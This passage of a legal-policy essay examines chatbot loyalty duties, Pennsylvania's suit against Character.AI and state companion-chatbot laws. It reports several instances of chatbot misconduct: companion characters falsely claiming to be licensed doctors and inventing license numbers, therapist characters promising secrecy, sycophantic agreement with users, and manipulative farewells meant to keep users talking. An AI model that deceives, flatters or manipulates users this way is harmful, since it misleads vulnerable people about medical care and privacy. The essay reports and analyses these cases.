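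Negligent undertaking is the closest of these claims to a fiduciary one. It applies when someone takes on a service that protects another person and performs it carelessly, if the carelessness increases the danger or the other person relies on the service. Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* reports that the pastor, Scott Winters, has sued OpenAI for negligent undertaking, among other claims. In 2025 he exchanged hundreds of messages with ChatGPT about recurring dizziness. His complaint alleges that it advised extreme rest in a recliner, drew on his religious beliefs, and told him the matter would not become urgent until he had had eight to ten episodes. He then suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. OpenAI says the model had safeguards that encouraged people in a medical crisis to seek professional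 help.

Winters can argue that OpenAI took on the job of advising him and did it badly. If OpenAI owed him a fiduciary duty, he could also argue that it had to tell him, without being asked, how unreliable the advice was and how the company gained from his continued use. His lawyers may have left that claim out because, unlike a product defect claim, it would require them to prove that OpenAI accepted a relationship of trust with him in particular.

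Elon Musk brought a claim of this kind against OpenAI, to which he had given large charitable donations in its early years. His suit included a claim for constructive fraud, which in California means gaining an advantage by misleading someone to whom one owes a fiduciary or confidential duty, even without intent to deceive. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a federal judge let the claim proceed toward trial. Chatbot users would benefit from not having to prove intent, but the order gives them little direct support because a donor's relationship with a charity is very different from a customer's relationship with an app.

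### A statute that presumes trust

Senator Jim Burgin, a North Carolina Republican, filed Senate Bill 624 on March 25, 2025. The Senate sent it to its rules committee the next day, and the UNC School of Government, which tracks state legislation, lists no later action. Burgin then introduced Senate Bill 963, whose loyalty clauses are nearly identical. It went to the same committee on May 4, 2026, and would take effect on January 1, 2027.

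Both bills define a "trusting party" as any user who gives a covered company personal information or enters into "any information relationship" with it, so it doesn't matter whether the operator accepted the user's trust. The woman would qualify on her first evening, and so would someone who only asked a general assistant to plan a trip. The rules cover companies with more than $100,000 in annual revenue, or more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States for at least half the year. Government services are exempt, as are educational and research services that make no commercial use of the chatbot.

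The main clause forbids a company to process data or design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". The bills define best interests as those affected when a user entrusts the company with data, labor or attention. Including attention is important because a manipulative farewell takes up the user's time. The definition may not cover a user's savings if the user only described a reckless plan and the chatbot encouraged it.

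Seven specific duties follow:

| Duty | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Emergencies | Detect and respond when users indicate that they intend to harm themselves or others, and put safety above its other interests |
| Emotional dependence | Detect and prevent it, and put the user's psychological well-being above engagement |
| Identity | Make clear that the chatbot is artificial when this isn't apparent |
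| Influence | Not influence users toward results that are against their best interests |
| Collection | Collect and store only the information it needs for a legitimate purpose |
| Personalization | Serve the user's best interests when tailoring content to her |
| Gatekeeping | Protect her interests when giving governments or others access to her data |

The duty on emergencies is narrower than its name suggests, because it requires "reasonably effective systems" only for a user who expresses an intention to do harm. A woman who asks whether she can stop her antidepressant has not expressed that intention, and neither had Winters, although he was dying.

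The duty on emotional dependence applies only to chatbots designed for social connection, extended human-like conversation or emotional support. A regulator would have to consider how the product works as well as what the company calls it, so an operator could not avoid the duty by relabeling its companion as a game. This clause is the most likely to cover the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied, because they help retain users at the users' expense.

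However, another part of Senate Bill 963 would make dependence difficult to detect. Companies would have to strip identifying details from users' data before storing or analyzing it, and automatically delete messages on services such as mental health support after 30 days. Dependence develops over months, so a company that can't link a user's conversations over that time would struggle to notice it. The deletion rule would also make it harder for users to prove violations in court. They would have two years to sue after discovering one, but the relevant conversations might already be gone.

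### Loyalty without a rule of accuracy

None of the loyalty duties requires a chatbot's answers to be correct. A company breaches them by designing a product against users' interests, and an unintended error about a drug does not obviously count as such a design. The woman's lawyer could invoke the duty on influence, arguing that the company trained the model to please users and so steered her toward quitting her medication. That argument would be strongest if the company had internal tests showing that its companion endorsed users' false beliefs.

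The bill's nearest thing to an accuracy rule is in a separate part on licensing. A company would need a license to operate a chatbot that "deals substantially with health information", which includes a user's symptoms, diagnoses and prescriptions. To keep the license, it would have to show in peer-reviewed controlled trials that the chatbot works, compare it with human experts, meet benchmarks set by the state's Department of Justice and pay for an annual outside audit. It would also have to disclose the service's limitations and how humans oversee it, which comes close to answering "Are you a licensed therapist?" before the user asks.

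This standard would be demanding, possibly more so than any existing rule on chatbots' medical answers. But the bill doesn't define "substantially". The word could cover only products sold for health care, or all the popular general assistants, since many people ask them about their health. Enforcement is also limited. The $50,000 civil penalty applies to the sections on identification and inspections, but not to the section that requires trials. Users' right to sue is in the loyalty part of the bill, so a user harmed by a health chatbot could not use that right just because the chatbot was unlicensed.

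The bill does dictate some content. Before each new interaction, the company would have to tell the user in under 300 words that the chatbot is not "human, human-like, or sentient", that it can't feel emotions "such as love or lust", and that it has no preferences. The user would have to click to confirm that they understand. Senate Bill 624 required this at the start of each new *session*, which is easier to apply. The newer bill doesn't define "interaction", so it could mean a single message.

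A company might reasonably object that the bill's required notice is not candid. The company would have to say that its companion is not human-like, even though it built the companion to be, and that the companion has no feelings, although researchers disagree about whether a language model could have anything like them. The notice would be more useful if it covered facts the company knows, such as how it makes money. The bill might forbid a design that exploits a user's attention, but it would not require anyone to tell her why the company wants her to keep using the chatbot. Investment advisers, by contrast, must disclose their conflicts of interest.

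The bill's remedies are stronger than theirs. An injured user could recover the greater of her actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, and no contract could waive her rights. The attorney general could also sue. If a companion used a manipulative farewell on 20 evenings, the user would receive $20,000 if a court counted each one as a violation that injured her, or $1,000 if it treated the whole design as a single violation. Even under the second reading, a company with 100,000 injured users in the state would be liable for $100 million.

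Sydney Batch, who leads the Senate's Democrats, tried to pass the duty of loyalty by adding it to a bill on children's social media accounts. Her proposal, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), also covered artificial intelligence in schools, paid influencers and sexually explicit AI images, and it would have forbidden companies to offer chatbot therapy to minors. It left out the health license, and with it the only requirement to show that a chatbot's advice is any good. The Senate tabled the amendment, but senators from both parties have now proposed almost the same duty of loyalty.

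### Information fiduciaries

The bills draw on a scholarly debate that began with privacy. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* credits the idea of information fiduciaries to Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor who wrote in 2001 that some online service providers already had every element of a fiduciary relationship with their users. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School made the idea famous. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he argued that companies such as Facebook and Google invite people to hand over personal information, know far more about their users than the users know about them, and are very hard to monitor. He concluded that they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, but weaker duties than a doctor owes, because people don't expect a search engine to look after their health.

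Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog turned the loyalty part into a rule about design. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), they argued that a company should not process data or build its tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust it, to the extent that those people have exposed themselves to it. The North Carolina bills follow this wording closely, which explains their unusual definition of best interests. Limiting the duty to what users expose stops the company from becoming responsible for a user's whole life. The limit also makes the duty an awkward fit for a companion chatbot, because a user may expose nearly their whole life to it.

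Privacy scholars worried mainly about what companies do with data. More recent proposals focus on what a chatbot tells the user, which can also be disloyal. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty on design, arguing that a company that builds a chatbot to behave like an adviser should take on an adviser's obligations. If a user asked about small-business loans, a chatbot whose maker takes money from payday lenders would have to disclose this, perhaps at the top of its reply. It would also gently challenge a user's impulses, which would help the woman who wants agreement with her plan.

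One reason Balkin's proposal never became law, according to Marks, is that digital platforms lack a defined purpose, users don't really delegate anything to them, and users aren't made vulnerable by trusting them in the way fiduciary law requires. He thinks AI systems sold as advisers, therapists and companions have all three features. His argument is convincing for a therapy app but less so for a companion, whose purpose can change from one sentence to the next. The woman also delegates little to her companion unless she lets it make decisions for her.

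### The duty to shareholders

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School published the best-known attack on the idea, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a duty to users would conflict with directors' duty to shareholders whenever the company makes money by capturing attention and data. A doctor can be paid and still serve her patient well, but a platform that depends on compulsive use would have to betray either its users or its shareholders. They also feared that the fiduciary label would make companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from structural remedies, such as breaking up dominant firms or restricting their business models.

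Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute requires loyalty to users, directors do not wrong shareholders by complying with it, any more than they do by obeying pollution limits. Corporate-law scholar Andrew Tuch reached a similar conclusion in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021).

A company can owe duties to both its shareholders and its customers. Charles Schwab, for example, has public shareholders, and its advisory subsidiaries owe fiduciary duties to their clients. But Khan and Pozen's worry about incentives still holds, because Schwab misled clients about the cash in their portfolios despite those duties, until the SEC stepped in. A duty of loyalty for chatbots would need an enforcer with access to the company's internal data.

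Changing a company's legal form would not substitute for a duty of loyalty. OpenAI's main business, a defendant in the *Lines* case, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. But Delaware law gives customers no right to sue over how the directors strike that balance.

### Who decides what is in a user's interest?

A loyal company has to know what its users' interests are. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) approaches this as an engineering problem, treating loyalty as alignment with the assessed best interests of the people the system serves. When a system serves many people, its designer has to aggregate their interests. For example, a thousand users may enjoy a chatbot's farewell that keeps one of them from sleeping. Averaging their interests would leave her unprotected, but ending every conversation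 early to protect her would let down the other 999.

Erickson accepts that a chatbot acting for a user's good could become overbearing, for example by lecturing a person who asks for the best vape. He thinks it should give the information with a warning, as an adviser would, and refuse only in egregious cases. He answers the complaint that the standard is unworkable by saying that law firms and medical offices manage to meet it. That comparison makes the proposal look somewhat more workable than it is, because a law firm has a trained person handling each client, while a chatbot company may have one employee for every hundred thousand users.

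The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, mainly criticized Senate Bill 624 as vague. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* argues that existing case law does not define the bill's duty of loyalty, and that companies would overcorrect to avoid liability, making companions harder for minors, or even everyone, to use. ITIF sees more reasonable options in clear disclosures, limits on gambling-like rewards and the involvement of licensed professionals in mental health chatbots.

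Courts have centuries of cases on loyalty, but those cases concern trustees, agents and directors with fairly definite tasks, and the bill's definition of best interests is new. Facing liability of $1,000 per violation, companies might find that the cheapest way to prevent emotional dependence is to make their chatbots dull, which could also harm users. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) recounts that some users reported a sense of loss when OpenAI tried to reduce displays of emotion and attachment in ChatGPT.

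But ITIF's preferred disclosures would not solve the main problem. In the warning-label experiment, users who knew they were talking to a flattering AI were just as swayed by it. According to Forkast, *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief from August 2026 on AI agents that act on a user's behalf, argues that transparency does not stop a company from steering users toward its own commercial interests. It calls for a fiduciary duty on those who build and deploy such agents. A legislature could make the general duty less vague by listing a few practices that always violate it, such as guilt-tripping a user who has said goodbye.

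### A duty of care or strict product liability

Fraser and colleagues prefer a general duty of care. They compared rules in Australia, California and New York with OpenAI's own policies and concluded that all of them target particular dangers, such as suicidal content, but do not address the power a company gains by managing people's intimate lives. Their duty would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Regulators and industry would develop guidance together, but following it would not be enough to satisfy the duty.

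They acknowledge that companies would press for precise rules. Britain set out to impose a broad duty of care on online platforms, but Parliament ended up passing what is in effect a set of specific obligations that protect a company if it meets them. An American legislature would face the same pressure, probably with more lawsuits.

The proposal overlaps substantially with a duty of loyalty because it includes users' best interests. Its reasonable-care requirement would be more useful for "Can I stop my medication?" because it covers dangerous mistakes that serve nobody's interest. An operator that skipped accuracy tests after giving its model a warmer personality would be in breach even if it gained nothing from the errors. Care alone would help less with "Why do you want me to stay?" because a hidden motive can be disloyal without causing foreseeable harm.

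The People-First Chatbot Bill relies instead on strict product liability, which makes a company pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, however careful the company was. The mushroom pickers in *Winter* lost because the court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. A statute that applied strict product liability to chatbots would remove that obstacle. Users would also not have to argue that a company had accepted their trust.

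Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect. California courts, for example, may weigh a design's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer design was feasible. If a companion chatbot is built on a general model that is more accurate about medicines, a user's lawyer can present that model as the safer design. The company could answer that users wanted the warmer personality, and a jury would have to decide whether the comfort justified the extra errors.

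Product liability has traditionally covered injury to people and damage to their property. If the woman stopped her antidepressant on a companion's advice and ended up in the hospital, she would have a claim. If the companion encouraged her to put her savings into a business that failed, she would have lost only money, which tort law usually leaves to contract and fraud law. A company that tuned its chatbot's farewells to keep her talking would not be liable to her unless the extra hours made her ill.

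## Pennsylvania against Character.AI

Under licensing law, a state can stop an unlicensed person from posing as a doctor even if nobody has been injured or followed the advice. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine asked a court for such an order against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The case depends on almost the same question as "Are you a licensed therapist?" But the company filed for bankruptcy in October, and it may no longer run the app by the time a court rules.

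### The investigator and "Emilie"

Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the board's evidence, which is a single conversation. An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account with his government email address and searched for "psychiatry". The search returned many characters, and he chose one called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by April 17.

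The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had trained at Imperial College London, had seven years' experience and was registered with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too, recalled "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave him a license number. The number is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license.

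The law firm Troutman, in *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026), writes that Emilie also claimed authority to prescribe. The petition doesn't quite allege this. The board's complaint is about who Emilie claimed to be, and the petition doesn't allege that anything Emilie said about depression was wrong.

The suit was the first from a task force of twelve department employees that had been looking for such chatbots since February. White (2026) reported in the Spotlight PA news article *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* that the state's new complaint line had received 18 complaints by May. The department would not tell White what had led it to Character.AI.

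### Why the board needs no victim

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act bars anyone but a medical doctor from practicing medicine, purporting to practice it, or "holding forth" as authorized to practice it, whether by using a title such as "physician" or in any other way. The board's specific allegations rest on the last of these, the rule against holding out. Emilie used the title of psychiatrist and gave a false license number, and the board treats each as a violation.

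Under the Act, "it shall not be necessary to show that any person is individually injured". This makes sense because most patients can't judge a doctor's skill, so the state checks it for them and reserves the title for those who pass. A false title undermines that system even if the impostor's advice is sound. Moffatt had to prove reliance and loss against Air Canada, but an investigator who was never depressed and never believed Emilie can supply all the evidence the board needs.

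It is harder to attribute the character's conduct to the company. The Act applies to persons, and Emilie isn't one. The board alleges that Character Technologies practices medicine unlawfully "by allowing" a character to hold itself out as a doctor when talking to the public. But allowing a claim is weaker than making it. For example, a dating site doesn't practice medicine when a user pretends to be a surgeon.

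The company's argument is strongest for Emilie's description, since Dechert says a user created the character. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and it may cover the words "Doctor of psychiatry". But the company's model produced the license number in reply to the investigator's question, so the number is much harder to treat as somebody else's speech. The Canadian tribunal's view that a chatbot is just part of the company's website would also support treating the number as the company's own speech. The sections of the Act that the board quotes also don't require the company to have known about Emilie.

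### What an injunction would require

Under the Act, a court that finds a violation "shall enjoin" the offender until the offender has a license. The state's petition asks for an order to stop "engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". According to Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the state also wants a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply while the case continues. The state seeks no damages, so the people behind those 45,500 interactions would receive no compensation.

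The wording of the requested order leaves its scope open. On the narrowest reading, the company would have to stop its characters from claiming a medical license. It could train the model to deny having one and block replies that contain a license number, and the state could check compliance by asking the characters again. A broader order would also cover titles, so the company would have to find every "doctor" among more than 18 million user-made characters. The investigator found a page of them with one search, which suggests this is feasible. The broadest order would forbid characters to assess anyone's symptoms, which would change the product far more than a ban on false credentials.

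### Can a disclaimer cure a false answer?

Character Technologies declined to discuss the suit but defended its product. The company said it tells users that its characters are not real people, that everything they say "should be treated as fiction", and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*). It says these notices were in place before the suit. Dechert summarizes the legal argument that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

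That would be a strong defense if a user sued for damages, as the Walters case against OpenAI showed. But the board doesn't have to prove reliance. To win with the same facts, the company has to argue that no holding out took place, because a character in a story isn't claiming anything about the real world. An actor who plays a surgeon on television isn't practicing medicine. The investigator's conduct helps the company. He created a character for himself before he talked to Emilie, and Emilie's description cast him as a patient, so a court could decide that both sides were playing roles.

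The comparison with television fails when the user asks a question about her own life. A viewer can't tell an actor that she feels empty and ask whether he is licensed where she lives, but a Character.AI user can ask a character. The reply "yes, I'm licensed in Pennsylvania" fits the story, but it is a false statement if the user is sincerely seeking care. The company can't always tell which kind of user is asking, so it must choose which one to protect. A user who wanted fiction loses a little realism if the character steps out of its role to answer this one question, while a user who wanted the truth may mistake a stranger's invention for medical care if the character stays in role.

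Most adults who read "this is not a real person" and think about it will realize that the character can't hold a license. But a person who asks about a license anyway has shown that the notice left her in doubt, and the false answer settles that doubt the wrong way. The answer is also more specific than the notice and comes later. Like Air Canada, Character Technologies would have trouble explaining why she should trust one part of its site over another.

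So a disclaimer probably shouldn't excuse a direct false answer to a sincere question, though it may well protect the company from users who never asked. We have little direct evidence about how people read these notices, since the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues didn't involve claimed credentials. Troutman points out that Pennsylvania sued despite the disclaimers, which shows how regulators see them but not how a judge will. In May 2026, New York's Senate passed a bill that would settle the point for that state by barring operators from using a notice that the chatbot isn't human to escape liability.

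### Five more false licenses

Other companion chatbots behaved similarly to Character.AI. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that Spotlight PA repeated the state's test in June on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose an existing doctor character or wrote a description to create one, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi all gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

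Some of the five cases are worse than others. Replika's character at first said that it couldn't give advice and suggested a healthcare provider. It produced a license number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who does this has made up the lie herself and is unlikely to be fooled by it, at least at first. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" already existed and had more than 1,300 followers, so a user who comes across her has no part in inventing her. The character suggested that the symptoms could come from depression, asked about family history, claimed five years of practice and gave its license number as "12345". The test was too small to show how often each product does this, but one clear instance may be enough for a holding-out claim.

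Kindroid gave White the most informative reply. When a user asks a character playing a physician for its license number, the company explained, the model "produces plausible-sounding output that matches the role", just as it would invent a patient's history. The model cannot look anything up in the medical board's registry. This fairly explains why nobody at Kindroid lied, but the company is also admitting that it knows what its product will do. If a user gets hurt, that knowledge brings the company close to liability under section 310 of the *Restatement*, which covers claiming knowledge one lacks.

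Replika told White that it "is not a medical triage service and has never offered itself as one". That may be true of its advertising, but the holding-out rule also covers what the character tells the user.

### Therapists who promise to keep a secret

In June 2025, well before the Pennsylvania suit, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025) to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and to the Federal Trade Commission. The coalition accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, which also lets people build characters, of promoting unlicensed chatbots that pose as mental health professionals.

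One example on Character.AI, according to TechSpot, was "Therapist: I'm a licensed CBT therapist". (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy, a common form of talk therapy.) Users had exchanged 46 million messages with it, making it much more heavily used than Emilie. Users could also see its false credential before starting a conversation, and an employee could have found it by typing "licensed" into the search box. After that complaint, Character Technologies could hardly say that Emilie's behavior was a surprise. Meta's example, "therapy: your trusted ear, always here", had 2 million interactions but claimed no license in its name, which makes it harder for a licensing board to act against.

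Hengesbach and Winters (2026) followed up with *No license required*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation. They held open-ended conversations about mental health with five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, and found weak safeguards, sycophancy and poor privacy protection. Several characters encouraged a negative attitude toward medical professionals, and the report's cover quotes one line, "Forget the professional advice for a moment". A woman who wants to stop her antidepressant might well take that as permission.

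In the two groups' testing, a therapist character assured the user, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes the line from a court filing by state attorneys general. A real therapist who says this is describing a professional duty, but the character had no such duty, and the company trains its models on users' conversations. Licensing law is poorly suited to stopping the promise itself, because friends also promise to keep secrets, and doing so isn't posing as a doctor.

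### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it announced that it wanted to sell or license substantially everything it owned, "free and clear" of other people's claims. Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale would have to address. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that these issues included chatbots posing as doctors, and that Pennsylvania was one of the signatories. The attorneys general did not yet object to a sale but reserved the right to do so.

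Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that Character.AI's draft contract for bidders left out all nine conditions the states had set. In mid-November the company chose an opening bid of $10 million in cash, plus some of its liabilities, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm that had existed for one day. The assets included the accounts of more than 21 million Americans, over 2.1 million of them minors, and their chats with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. By then 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported their warning that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data.

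The auction on December 1 raised the price considerably. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of the bid is cash. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs will receive adults' chats, which the company says lets users keep their characters and histories, but it will not receive minors' accounts and data, which is a concession to the states. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the deal at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

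**The lawsuit.** The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania does not appear to have ruled on the board's request. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, as long as they aren't trying to collect money. The board wants only an injunction, so its suit can probably go on. But if the sale closes at the end of December as planned, Character Technologies will have no chatbots to restrain. A "free and clear" sale can protect a buyer from the seller's old debts, but the buyer must still obey the Medical Practice Act afterward. To enforce it, the board might have to bring Smirks and Pangs into the case or start a new one. New evidence would be easy to gather, since an investigator could ask Emilie the same questions again.

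Injured users are in a weaker position than the board. Those claiming money will generally have to seek it from whatever the bankruptcy leaves for creditors, and a duty of candor enforced only through damages would do little for users if the operator has run out of money.

Character.AI and its characters had each made users a promise about their conversations. The company wrote in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argues its policy nevertheless permits a transfer like this one. Under bankruptcy law, a company that has told customers it won't transfer their personal information to outsiders can't simply sell that information, and a court may have to hear from a consumer privacy ombudsman before it approves a sale that departs from the policy. An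 ombudsman has been working on this case since November 18.

But "just between you and me" was never in the policy. A judge who compares the sale with the written terms could approve it without considering what the therapist characters had told people, although a lonely user is much more likely to remember a character's promise than to have read the terms. If a character's claim to have a license counts as the company's statement, its promise of secrecy should too. The attorneys general at least quoted that promise to the judge, and they also asked him to exclude some sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale, because deleting a chat does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from it.

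### The woman's questions under licensing law

Licensing law clearly covers a false "yes" to "Are you a licensed therapist?", but not always through the statute in this case, the Medical Practice Act, which concerns doctors. Pennsylvania licenses psychologists and counselors under other laws, so a character that posed as one of those would need a separate claim. Some states have gone further and banned chatbots from claiming any license. The Pennsylvania rule is also limited to false claims. If a character had answered the question with Replika's line, "Let's focus on getting you feeling better, shall we?", it would have claimed nothing, and the woman still wouldn't know whether it was licensed.

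The question "Can I stop my medication?" is a harder case. The Act forbids unlicensed practice as well as false titles, and a chatbot that asks a user about her dose and symptoms and then tells her to quit is arguably practicing medicine, even if it doesn't claim to be a doctor. The petition makes this kind of allegation in general terms. If a court accepted it, general assistants might be breaking the law many times a day. Judges would probably look for a way to avoid that result, and free speech objections would be stronger against a ban on advice than against a ban on fake licenses.

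Even a win on that point would not ensure accurate answers, because licensing law regulates who may speak. Emilie would still have posed as a psychiatrist if it had given a correct schedule for reducing the dose. A chatbot that says it is not a doctor but gets the schedule wrong does not violate the rule against holding oneself out as one. The physician Jennifer Kraschnewski told White that in a study she co-authored, common language models reached an accurate diagnosis about 76% of the time, with an error rate more than double the average physician's. A ban on unlicensed practice would block the correct answers as well as the wrong ones.

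The other two questions are almost entirely outside licensing law. Agreeing with a reckless plan doesn't require a license. The woman may take the agreement more seriously if it comes from a fake psychiatrist, but the board's case would still be about the use of the title. "Why do you want me to stay?" concerns the company's income, and the duty to disclose a financial interest, as Golde had to disclose his to Moore, is one that doctors owe their patients. An injunction would order Character.AI's operator to stop presenting its characters as doctors, but it would not give the operator a doctor's duties toward the people who keep talking to them.

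## What state chatbot laws require to be true

Pennsylvania had to rely on a statute about human impostors to act against Character.AI. Since 2025, other states have passed laws specifically for chatbots. These laws mostly regulate what users learn about the chatbot itself, such as whether it is human or holds a license. Very few provisions concern whether its advice is correct, and most of those either protect only minors or are optional for operators.

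### Therapy chatbots in Utah and Illinois

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or House Bill 452, lets companies offer therapy chatbots under certain conditions. It took effect on May 7, 2025. The law covers a chatbot that uses generative AI to hold the kind of conversation a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist, if the operator presents the chatbot as able to help with mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe that it can. An operator therefore can't avoid the law merely by advertising "life coaching" instead of therapy.

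The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user can start, when she returns after more than a week away, and whenever she asks. If it advertises a product in a conversation, it must label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business deal behind it. The operator may not sell a user's messages or use them to choose which products to advertise to her. If a user mentioned that she couldn't sleep, for example, the operator could not use that remark to pick a sleeping pill to promote to her.

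These rules resemble an investment adviser's duty to disclose conflicts of interest, but they cover only advertisements. An operator that earns more when users keep their subscriptions does not have to disclose that interest. It may also use the woman's messages to decide whether to show her an advertisement for the chatbot itself.

Utah's law addresses accuracy as part of a legal defense. If the state accuses an operator of violating its professional licensing law, which forbids unlicensed practice, the operator can defend itself by showing that it wrote a safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot and how the operator tests it, before release and regularly afterward, to ensure that it poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed human. It must also provide for "regular, objective reviews of safety,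 accuracy, and efficacy" and put users' mental health ahead of "engagement metrics or profit". The operator must keep records of the underlying models, which would help a regulator compare a companion chatbot with its original model.

Utah rewards companies that test their chatbots' answers, so the state doesn't have to decide which answers are true. But a company that skips the tests breaks no rule. It only loses a defense that applies to licensing cases. A user who sued for negligence could still cite the policy requirements as evidence of what a careful company does.

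Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids companies to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to the public, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. It has applied since August 1, 2025, according to the state's compiled statutes. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling or drafting notes, but they may not let it treat clients or judge their emotions. Illinois can fine up to $10,000 per violation, while Utah's limit is $2,500.

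The Illinois rule prohibits operators from offering a chatbot as therapy, even if its advice is flawless. A companion that gives terrible advice might be legal if it offers no therapy. But it isn't always clear whether a companion offers therapy, because the act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and a companion that relieves loneliness arguably improves it. Most companion apps will probably rely on the act's exemption for public self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy.

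The Illinois approach takes a bad option away from people who can't afford a therapist without giving them a better one. It also gives companies no reason to improve their chatbots' answers. Utah's approach does more for candor, and would do even more if it required the testing.

### Why the counts of state laws differ

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists at least eight states with laws solely about mental health chatbots. The first were Nevada, Utah and Illinois, followed by Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) omits Utah and Delaware and adds Colorado. Utah's absence makes sense because it allows such chatbots, and Delaware's law may also stop short of a ban. Colorado may be included because of House Bill 26-1139, which set requirements for AI in health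 care, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*.

Twelve states have passed companion chatbot laws. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, report that those of New York, California and Hawaii are in force. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) also counted twelve in June, but it named only eleven states and noted that Hawaii's governor had yet to sign. Rhode Island has both kinds of law, so the DLA Piper lists cover nineteen states. JCOTS counted sixteen in July, presumably because it used a different definition.

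### Which chatbots are companions

New York and Oregon define a companion by its behavior. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines it as a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship. To qualify, the system must remember earlier conversations, ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that never brings up a user's feelings on its own probably falls outside this definition, even if the user confides in it every night.

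The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or Senate Bill 243, covers any system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service and research, but people use general assistants for much more than that. Washington's definition is similar but doesn't mention social needs. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) warns that a company could fall under this definition just by trying to build brand loyalty with a friendly chatbot.

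Colorado's law is broader still. It applies to any publicly accessible AI system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). Tobey and colleagues find similarly broad wording in the laws of Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska.

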